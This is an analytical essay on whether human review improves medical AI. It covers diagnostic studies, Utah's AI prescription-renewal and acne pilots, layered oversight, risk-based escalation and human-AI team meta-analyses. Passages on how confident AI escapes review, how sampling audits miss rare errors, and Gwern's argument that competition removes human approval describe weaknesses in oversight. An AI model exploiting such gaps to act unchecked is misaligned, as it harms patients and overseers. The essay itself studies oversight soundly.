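In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published the most prominent recent version of the case for removing the person. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue roughly as follows:

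1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skills.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to correct its errors tends to make the results worse.
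4. So AI alone will probably be ready to provide the best cognitive care in some workflows, "maybe many", by 2030.

The argument leaves out surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures, which today's robots can't perform by themselves. Epocrates quotes the argument's closing words, that its conclusion is "unsettling but seems probable."

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the question. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has a stake in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company run by his son and co-author Neal Khosla. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Neal Khosla described the company's founding mission as "proving AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine." The other two authors, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, work at the University of Pennsylvania. Since the doctors'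 associations have the opposite financial interest, readers have good reason to examine the studies themselves rather than rely on either side's conclusions.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several studies comparing AI with physicians or standard care. Physician judges rated Google's AMIE, a conversational system, favourably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of simulated consultations, against 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system correctly diagnosed about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians did, but those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial with real patients with diabetes, those who used a voice-based AI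 to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

### How a 2024 model compared with physicians

The best support for the first premise is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which *Science* published in April. The paper reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, five with written cases and one with emergency department records.

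| Experiment | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 143 hard published cases | Right diagnosis on its list in 78% | Less accurate on a subset of 101 |
| 20 virtual patients, each in four stages | Perfect score for reasoning in 78 of 80 responses | Senior doctors 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 |
| 5 cases about what to do next | Median score 89% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4's help |
| 6 diagnostic cases never made public | Median score 97% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4's help |
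| 5 cases about estimating probabilities | Similar to GPT-4 | 553 practitioners, with much more varied estimates |
| 76 emergency patients, at triage | Exact or very close diagnosis in 67% | 55% and 50% |

In the emergency experiment, the researchers randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital and used the information available in their records at three points: triage, the first examination by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they usually said they couldn't tell.

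At triage, the model was right or very close for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 for the better physician. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two patients, 62 to 60. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least was known about the patients and a fast second opinion is most useful. But two physicians are a tiny sample, and the two scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time.

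Some of the results don't support the abstract's claim that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments". On the six unpublished cases, the model's lead of about 20 points over physicians with ordinary resources narrowly missed statistical significance. It also wasn't significantly better at listing diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), used the word "superhuman" throughout, but the *Science* version dropped it.

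The model was already old when the paper appeared. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December, so by December 2026 the results describe systems about two years old. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better. If so, the published scores probably understate what AI can now do on cases like these, but written cases still differ from real patients, whichever model is tested.

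### From better answers to better care

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to good care. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Peter Brodeur points out that a model could name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that harm the patient. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home, which his study didn't score.

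The physician Sumant Ranji makes a more general objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, drawing on past efforts to improve hospitals. Those efforts often measured processes, such as whether doctors followed a guideline, because outcomes were harder to measure. He says hospitals learned that a better process score didn't necessarily mean healthier patients. Four of the five tasks in the JAMA article are processes, and the fifth, managing chronic disease, can be too if researchers score the plan instead of following the patient. Ranji cites a Kenyan trial in which AI support improved doctors' written plans but had no effect on treatment failure.

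That trial gave AI to clinicians as an aid, so it provides little evidence about AI working alone. Ranji's objection also applies to human review. Requiring a signature on every report is a process too, and hospitals that require one seldom have evidence that it helps patients. His argument is a good reason to demand trials that measure outcomes before removing the physician, but not a reason to expect their results to favor the physician.

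Such trials are scarce. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists eight comparisons of physicians with AI, including the one by Brodeur and colleagues. Researchers used written cases, actors playing patients or old hospital records, and none of the eight put AI in charge of a real patient's care. Tidy cases help the AI because somebody has already decided which facts matter. Some of the set-ups also held the physicians back, for instance by making them question patients through an unfamiliar text chat. Nobody knows how much these two biases favour the AI.

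The same comment describes a test of 31 language models on 100 real requests from primary care doctors for specialist advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's score on tests of medical knowledge only moderately predicted its safety. A hospital that chooses a model by its diagnostic scores could therefore pick a dangerous one.

Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim of AI superiority "unproven" because it lacks real-world studies. Emanuel agrees that more studies are needed and says the rules on approval, liability and payment prevent them. That may be true, but then the 2030 date depends on a forecast about institutions as well as one about software. Emanuel also expects hospitals to keep some doctors who can work without AI, in case of a power cut or cyberattack.

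Patients may want a doctor for other reasons, such as comfort. Prasad, a physician who finds the JAMA article plausible, guesses that an oncologist spends about 5% of the week on long conversations about dying. A nurse with a good bedside manner might handle those conversations better. If so, patients' need for human contact is a reason to keep somebody with them, but not necessarily the person who now checks the diagnosis.

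### Whether the gap will widen

On 70 of the published cases, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for the older GPT-4. AI has kept improving since then, and few people now dispute that half of the second premise. The gap between AI and physicians can still stop growing on particular tasks, because a model that scores 97% on a set of cases has almost no room to improve, while physicians at 74% have plenty. In the emergency department, the gap narrowed simply because more test results came in.

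The other half of the premise, that doctors will get worse, depends partly on how hospitals use AI. If doctors lose skill because they have stopped practising, automation has itself widened the gap between doctors and AI that is used to argue for it.

### When a weaker reviewer makes things worse

Emanuel defended the third premise to Southwick by arguing that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who changes its answers is more likely to add a mistake than to remove one. This is partly arithmetic, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for the doctor to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

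If a radiologist corrects 40% of the software's errors and the software is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, the radiologist fixes four. Review then does net harm if the radiologist also changes more than four of the 90 right answers to wrong ones, or about one in 22. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, that limit falls to about one in 250. Few people are careful enough to stay within the limit at Emanuel's 0.1%, which is about one in 2,500.

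But this doesn't prove the premise, because reviewers can also become more careful about which answers they change. Review makes accuracy worse only if the reviewer intervenes often and badly. A radiologist who overrules the software only when it lacks relevant information, such as a record of a recent operation, will rarely change a right answer to a wrong one. If the radiologist approves everything, accuracy stays the same and the radiologist's time is wasted.

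The JAMA article gives two reasons to think that doctors make AI's results worse. The first is research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies find this tendency, and it is strongest in highly trained experts. The second is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. In three of the trials tabulated in Nature Medicine, physicians with AI also scored lower than AI alone, with 76% against 92% on diagnosis, 51.7% against 59.1%, and 43.0% against 43.7% on treatment decisions. In all three, AI helped physicians reach their own answers. Physicians who review a finished answer might do better or worse.

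Most of these studies compare AI with a group of physicians, but a hospital needs to know how AI compares with the physician who would review its cases. In Brodeur's emergency experiment, the two physicians differed by about nine points at the second and third stages, so the comparison depends heavily on which physician is used. Grove and Meehl were unpersuaded by the defence that a particular clinician might beat the formula. If only one or two clinicians in a hundred do, they asked, why should any particular clinician expect to be one of them? They also warned that the best performer in a small study may just have been lucky. They proposed recording each clinician's hits and misses, which a hospital could do before deciding whose review to keep.

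A reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can still be useful. Suppose that on 100 scans the software would be right 90 times and a radiologist, reading alone, 80 times. Both are right on 74 scans, only the software is right on 16, only the radiologist is right on six, and both are wrong on four. If the radiologist's reading is used whenever the two disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If the radiologist could recognise those six scans and overrule the software only on them, accuracy would rise to 96%. Physicians still match or beat AI in a few studies, including some on patients with atypical features, according to the JAMA article, so such patients may be good cases to look for.

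Chess, which the article uses as a parallel, suggests that people can keep helping a machine for some time after it becomes better than they are. According to the article, an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and computers had overtaken the best mixed teams by 2017. Gwern would put the second date nearer 2007. On either account, people remained useful for a while, so a hospital can't infer from its software's higher score that its radiologists have become a burden.

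### Systems that do not wait

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a different reason to expect people to disappear from the loop. It responds to a proposal that, for safety, AI should only give advice while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that users of such systems would lose to users of systems that act on their own.

The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the speed of a whole process is limited by the parts that don't get faster. If an AI takes an hour to analyse a contract and a lawyer takes ten minutes to approve the result, removing the lawyer saves a seventh of the time. If a better AI does the analysis in one minute, approval takes up ten of the eleven minutes, and a firm that skips it works eleven times as fast. Each improvement in the AI makes approval a larger share of the total time. Gwern also expects systems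 that act to learn faster than systems that only advise, because they can choose what data to gather next.

Gwern's example is high-speed trading, where a firm can't wait for many human approvals and stay profitable. Trading this fast is also dangerous. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour, before people could work out what was wrong. Competition had pushed the firm to trade at that speed and also made its failure expensive.

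The strength of the pressure depends on the work. Traders compete over fractions of a second, and a patient with a bleed may benefit from a report that arrives ten minutes sooner, but few people choose an architect for speed. Regulation can also reduce the pressure. If every hospital in a country must have a radiologist sign each scan, no hospital there loses business to a rival that skips this step. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change, but insists that the pressure will remain.

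Gwern predicts that firms will replace people even with AI that is inferior in many respects, provided it is much cheaper or faster. A hospital short of money might therefore drop its radiologists before software can read scans as well as they do, a decision that neither Meehl's nor Emanuel's argument would justify.

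## The case for moving people from single decisions to the whole system

If approval takes up a growing share of the time, as Gwern predicts, an organisation can give people different work instead of having them approve everything or removing them altogether. On this middle view, people decide which tasks the software may do, test it before letting it work alone, check samples of its output and handle the cases it does badly. They don't approve the rest of its output. A radiologist might spend the morning on 20 difficult scans and the afternoon finding out why the software missed two bleeds last month, instead of signing 200 drafts.

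Supporters of this view agree with Emanuel and the Khoslas that a routine signature often adds little, but they still want people in control of the system. They also point out that some faults show up only when somebody compares hundreds of results.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which differ in what the overseer looks at and what the overseer can change.

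| Layer | What the overseer looks at | What the overseer can do | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs as they appear | Stop, change or override an output before it does harm | A radiologist corrects the draft report on one patient |
| Systemic | Results from many cases, over days or weeks | Retrain or redesign the system, or change how staff use it | A safety officer watches for a gradual fall in accuracy |
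| Compliance | Whether the system meets legal and contractual duties | Enforce those duties | A compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining |

Overseers in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and then intervene. They also pass problems to each other. Suppose a radiologist notices that the software keeps missing one kind of bleed. The radiologist can correct today's report and tell the safety officer, who checks whether other patients were affected. The hospital's radiology committee may then limit the software to certain groups of patients, while the clinical lead suspends it for the others and informs the vendor. One person can hold several of these roles.

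Gaube and colleagues want the layers of their framework to reinforce each other and don't recommend taking people off single cases, although they accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact. The middle position goes further by reducing real-time oversight and relying more on the other two layers. This has a hidden drawback because radiologists who no longer read most scans stop noticing the odd patterns they used to report, so the safety officer loses a source of warnings and needs audits to replace it.

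### Which cases should go to a person

Selective escalation means sending a person only the cases that are high-risk or that the system is uncertain about. A Swedish mammography trial similarly used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan.

A simple rule for choosing the cases follows from comparing two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, *q* the probability that the answer is still wrong after review, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *c* the cost of the review. Acting without review costs *pL* on average, and acting after review costs *qL* + *c*. Review is worth its cost when the first figure is larger than the second, which means:

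(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose an error costs $5,000 and a review costs $30. If review cuts the chance of error from 2% to 1%, it saves $50 on average, for a net gain of $20. If it cuts the chance from 1.2% to 1%, it saves only $10, for a net loss of $20. Review breaks even when it cuts the chance of error by 0.6 percentage points.

The value of a review depends on how much the reviewer improves the answer, so a high chance of error does not justify review by itself. If the AI has a 30% chance of being wrong about a strange scan and the radiologist would do no better, the hospital should order another test. The value of *q* also includes right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. At the invented hospital B, where review raised the error rate from 10% to 13%, review would not be worth doing even if it were free. At hospital A, where review cut the error rate from 10% to 6%, each review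 would be worth $200 at the same loss per error.

The rule keeps a person in the loop when errors are very serious. If an error costs $500,000, a $30 review pays for itself even if it prevents only six errors in 100,000 cases.

Following the rule also means accepting some errors that review would have prevented. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are of the first kind (2% falling to 1%) and 9,000 of the second (1.2% falling to 1%). Reviewing them all costs $300,000 and prevents 28 errors, worth $140,000. Reviewing only the 1,000 costs $30,000 and prevents ten errors, worth $50,000. The second policy saves $270,000 but lets through 18 more errors, and anyone who adopts it has to be willing to defend those errors to the people they harm.

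### Where the rule fails

The most serious weakness is that *p* is usually the system's own estimate. Suppose the hospital buys new scanners, and the software is now wrong in 6% of the 9,000 cases where it estimates a 1.2% risk of error. If review would still have cut the error rate to 1%, skipping it saves $30 per case but loses an average of $250, and 450 preventable errors get through. Nobody notices them because nobody reviews the cases the software is confident about.

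The remedy is to send people a random sample of the cases the software is confident about. In a sample of 300, an auditor who knew the right answers would expect to find three or four errors if the software's confidence were accurate, and 18 if the true error rate were 6%. That audit costs $9,000 at $30 a case. The sample has to be random because auditing the cases the software flags wouldn't measure the error rate among those it doesn't.

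The other quantities are also hard to estimate. A reviewer's *q* measured in a careful trial may not hold on a busy ward, especially if approval fatigue sets in. The hospital pays for the review while the patient suffers most of the loss, which gives the hospital a reason to set *L* too low. The rule treats cases as separate, although one fault can produce the same error in thousands of them. It also leaves out the argument that a person should judge a defendant even if software would be more accurate.

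### How Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah is testing the middle position on real patients. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend particular state rules for a company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot. The service went live in January 2026.

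A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, changes in health and whether the medicine is working. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. It could originally renew about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances. If the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, the software passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

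Normally, only licensed professionals may authorise a prescription renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) waives this rule so that the AI can authorise renewals. The licensing division promises not to treat this as unlawful conduct while Doctronic keeps to the terms. It also promises not to discipline doctors just for being named as the prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient. The AI is exempt from the duty to keep medical records and make them available to telehealth patients, although Doctronic agreed to log each decision. Federal law still applies, and a patient who is harmed can still sue.

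The agreement reduces the doctor's role in three phases, from being in the loop to being over it. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal after the AI has issued it. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later made the first phase harder to pass. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals before it can move to the second phase, and the office must approve the move. The change is sensible because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets could otherwise have allowed unsupervised renewals of blood thinners.

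### The medical board's request to stop

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because a patient whose prescription is renewed without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

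The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to examine the data. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, recalled the message more bluntly as "no, you don't have a say in it."

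The state's answer dealt with the first phase, which is meant to test whether the state can move beyond it. The American College of Physicians objected to what comes afterwards, when an AI could approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) similarly argued that renewals often depend on overdue laboratory work or changes in the patient's condition.

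Two weeks after the board's letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) described information the AI lacks. The pharmacy database lists which drugs a patient has collected, but a full health record may also show failing kidneys, falling blood pressure or a note from last week telling the patient to stop the drug. A patient taking an antidepressant may not mention a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The office conceded that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

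The office nevertheless decided not to require access to the record, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and many of them might lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their record or take a free video appointment, and note why any patients decline. It also noted that a doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The board was therefore comparing the AI with how renewals ought to work. It would be fairer to compare it with current practice, but a pharmacist who has known the patient for years may have information that a chatbot lacks.

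The most useful result of the argument may have been a change to the list of drugs. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular medicines, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. For certain blood thinners, it wanted questions about bleeding before every refill, a first supply of only 30 days and a doctor's visit at about day 90. Flecainide has since come off the list, along with the headache drug butalbital. The strongest practical argument for moving experts' attention to the system is that removing a drug protects everyone who might have asked for it, while a doctor who spots one dangerous renewal protects only that patient.

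### What the results show

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents. According to the office's public page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as carrying at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

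Results after five months appear in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, as percentages without the number of cases. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommended renewal in 720. The reviewing doctor agreed in 655 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 65.
- The AI passed 280 to a doctor. The doctor thought this was right in 193 and overcautious in 87.

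The 65 patients are the main concern because, in the second phase, they would get their drugs before the doctor asked a question. Most would probably come to no harm, since a doctor who asks for a blood test doesn't necessarily expect a bad result. The 87 unnecessary referrals took some time, but the office said it was in no hurry to save time.

Agreement with a doctor is also an imperfect measure of safety. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily detect a question it had failed to ask. It is unclear how high agreement can go. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, a target much above 91% might reward lenient reviewers more than better software. Comparing patients' outcomes after their renewals with those of similar patients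 who went through a clinic would settle the matter.

In July the Associated Press reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The published results therefore describe the system with doctors reviewing its orders, and can't show how safe it is without that review.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went a step further, with a pilot in which AI diagnoses a condition and issues the first prescription. The pilot, run by Nolla Health, treats adults with mild to moderate acne. The system uses photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to set questions to choose from treatments that doctors have approved in advance. It can prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. The company says clinicians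 agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

The new scheme also starts with human review of every prescription. The table compares the original plan for Doctronic with two accounts of the new scheme: *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), which describes Nolla's pilot, and the state's FAQ, which gives the general rules for first prescriptions.

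| Stage | Doctronic renewals, original plan | Nolla acne prescriptions | State rules for first prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal | 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription | Two independent doctors approve each prescription |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards | 500 patients, a doctor reviews prescriptions daily, afterwards | Doctors review prescriptions weekly, afterwards |
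| 3 | Monthly review of 5–10% | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of at least 10% |

The accounts differ on how many doctors review each case at the start and how often they review cases later. Under the state's rules, the AI can leave the first stage only if, across hundreds of cases, it agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time and never fails to stop when a patient should have been excluded. If a serious adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full review.

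A hundred patients are too few to establish much about rare harm. If none of them suffers a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That may be tolerable for acne cream, because most mistakes are mild and a patient can stop using it. For a heart drug, a hundred patients would be far too few.

State officials also can't waive federal rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions about whether the system is a medical device and whether it first needed permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought it.

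### Licensing the system

Utah's agreements are temporary exceptions for named companies. A more permanent version of the middle position is to license medical AI, much as states license doctors. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed this in JAMA in May 2026, three months before the journal published the argument for autonomous AI. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, and wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced licensing bills.

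The slides for Utah's medical board outline how a licence might work. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would continue to enforce standards. The residency is the most promising part, because supervised work shows how the system behaves with patients who leave things out and records that don't match. Test scores are only a moderate guide to a model's safety, so an examination alone would be a weak basis for a licence.

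But software differs from a doctor in ways that weaken the comparison. A doctor changes little in the month after passing an examination, while a company can replace a model overnight. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it got at first. A licence would have to cover a particular version for particular tasks, and regulators would have to decide which updates require a new test. Regulators might also hesitate to suspend a widely used system, because all its patients would lose it on the same day, whereas suspending one doctor disrupts one practice.

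### How much freedom people give AI agents

Programmers have been making a similar shift without a regulator. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. New users let it act without asking permission for each step in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. The longest turns, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

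This looks like a move from being in the loop to being on it. But the higher rate of interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users oversee the agent better. A beginner who is asked to approve every step can refuse a bad one, so has less need to interrupt. The figures also don't measure how many errors either group missed.

Claude Code did some of the escalating itself. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is useful, but like the escalation rule, it fails when the agent is confidently wrong, because the agent then doesn't stop to ask. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents other companies had built on its models were irreversible. Letting an agent carry on and checking its work later is reasonable in programming, where a bad edit can usually be undone, but less so in medicine,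 where a patient can't undo a week on the wrong drug.

### Late discovery and cases without an owner

The main objection to reviewing work in bulk is that reviewers find harm to an individual late, if at all. In the third phase of Doctronic's original plan, doctors would not review 90–95% of renewals. Even if a renewal was in the sample, a patient with a 30-day supply could finish it before the monthly review. The patient can ask for a doctor at any time, but someone whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel no reason to ask.

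Sampling is also poor at finding rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and doctors check 500 out of 10,000, there is about a 61% chance that the sample contains no dangerous renewals. Someone reviewing every case would at least have a chance to stop each one. Better targeting helps, such as checking all renewals of the riskiest drugs and only a few of the rest, but it requires knowing which renewals are more likely to be dangerous.

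A second objection is that nobody may feel responsible for an individual case. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two officially appointed overseers would each assume the other would handle a problem. Spreading oversight across layers adds people who could make that assumption. The safety officer monitors the error rate and the compliance officer checks that the rules are followed, but perhaps neither is responsible for an individual patient's renewal.

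Utah puts a licensed doctor's name on every prescription. In its FAQ, the state describes that doctor as accountable and says the usual licensing standards are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 agreement, in which the division promised not to enforce several of those standards against a doctor who merely lends a name to the AI's renewals. Doctronic's terms of service also ruled out liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees, until the office proposed removing the malpractice exclusion and lifting the cap for renewals. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts had not yet decided whether the company would be liable for mistakes as a doctor is.

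The problem would grow as doctors took on more patients. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, hopes that handing routine work to AI will let doctors manage thousands more. A doctor could still take responsibility for the list of drugs, the audits and the decision to switch the system off. But the doctor would know most of the patients only as entries in a monthly report, and a patient harmed by a bad renewal could not ask anyone who had looked at the case.

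## Does adding a person make the result more accurate?

Experiments on people working with AI only partly support the idea that a doctor would catch a mistake in an automated renewal, though a patient harmed by an unreviewed one may well believe it. On average, people get better results with AI than without it. But when the AI is better at the task than the person, adding the person has tended to make the AI's results worse. The exceptions help explain what a reviewer has to do to be useful.

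### The average across experiments

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The JAMA article on autonomous medical AI relied on this analysis, but most of the AI systems in the experiments predate today's language models, so the pooled results are now mainly of historical interest.

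Vaccaro and her co-authors compared the experiments using Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, with a slight correction for small samples. If radiologists' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and radiologists with AI average 5 points more than those without it, *g* is 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

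Across 370 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, using AI systems that were right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with AI, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

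The newer analysis covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers in *AutoAnalysis*, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Despite the large change in the technology, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

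The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a score for the AI alone. The other experiments can show that AI helped a person, but not whether adding the person improved on the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20, which was still statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. When a person and an AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in the experiment becomes the baseline, and some of its lead will be luck.

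The average is also a poor guide to any particular workplace, because more than 92% of the variation in each comparison reflected real differences between experiments, not chance. The experiments measured different outcomes, including speed, creative quality and accuracy, so nobody can convert −0.35 into a number of extra misdiagnoses.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this second analysis. They screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 for full reading, kept 420 papers and extracted the numbers. A model from a different company then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions at screening and 83% at full reading, and found no errors in the extracted numbers. The researchers also checked small samples, so they were over the loop rather than in it. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in nearly 10% of all the papers. But such errors could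 produce the main result only if they consistently biased it in one direction, and the earlier analysis, which used conventional methods, found the same result.

The most encouraging result is that combinations of people and AI did better, on both comparisons, when each handled a different part of the task. For example, a radiologist might examine the patient while software reads the scan, instead of rereading the scan to approve the software's report. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as a hypothesis, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion.

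### What a person must do to improve on a better AI

People often fail to improve on a stronger AI, and the averages don't show why. A proof in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) leaves only one possible reason.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a knee scan shows an injury, and somebody then makes a final decision. If that decision always matches their answer when they agree, it can differ from the AI's answer only when the doctor disagreed and prevailed. Each of these overrides either corrects an error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one, as at the invented hospitals A and B.

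The pair therefore beats the AI if and only if the right overrides outnumber the wrong ones. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, a pair that beats the AI also beats the doctor, so this condition decides whether there is synergy. Campagner and colleagues call this condition human correction.

The proof implies that explanations, training and trust can improve the pair's accuracy only by changing which of the AI's answers the person overrules. Even a doctor who is accurate overall may overrule the AI on the wrong cases.

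Campagner and colleagues then looked at seven medical datasets. In each, doctors committed to an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The table gives the counts for two of the datasets.

| | Knee MRI scans | Colorectal endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Doctor overrode the AI and was right | 202 | 954 |
| Doctor overrode the AI and was wrong | 238 | 251 |
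| Doctor switched to the AI's answer and was right | 46 | 827 |
| Doctor switched to the AI's answer and was wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Doctor rejected an answer both had given and was right | 1 | 245 |
| Doctor rejected an answer both had given and was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Accuracy of doctor alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of final decision | 77% | 80% |

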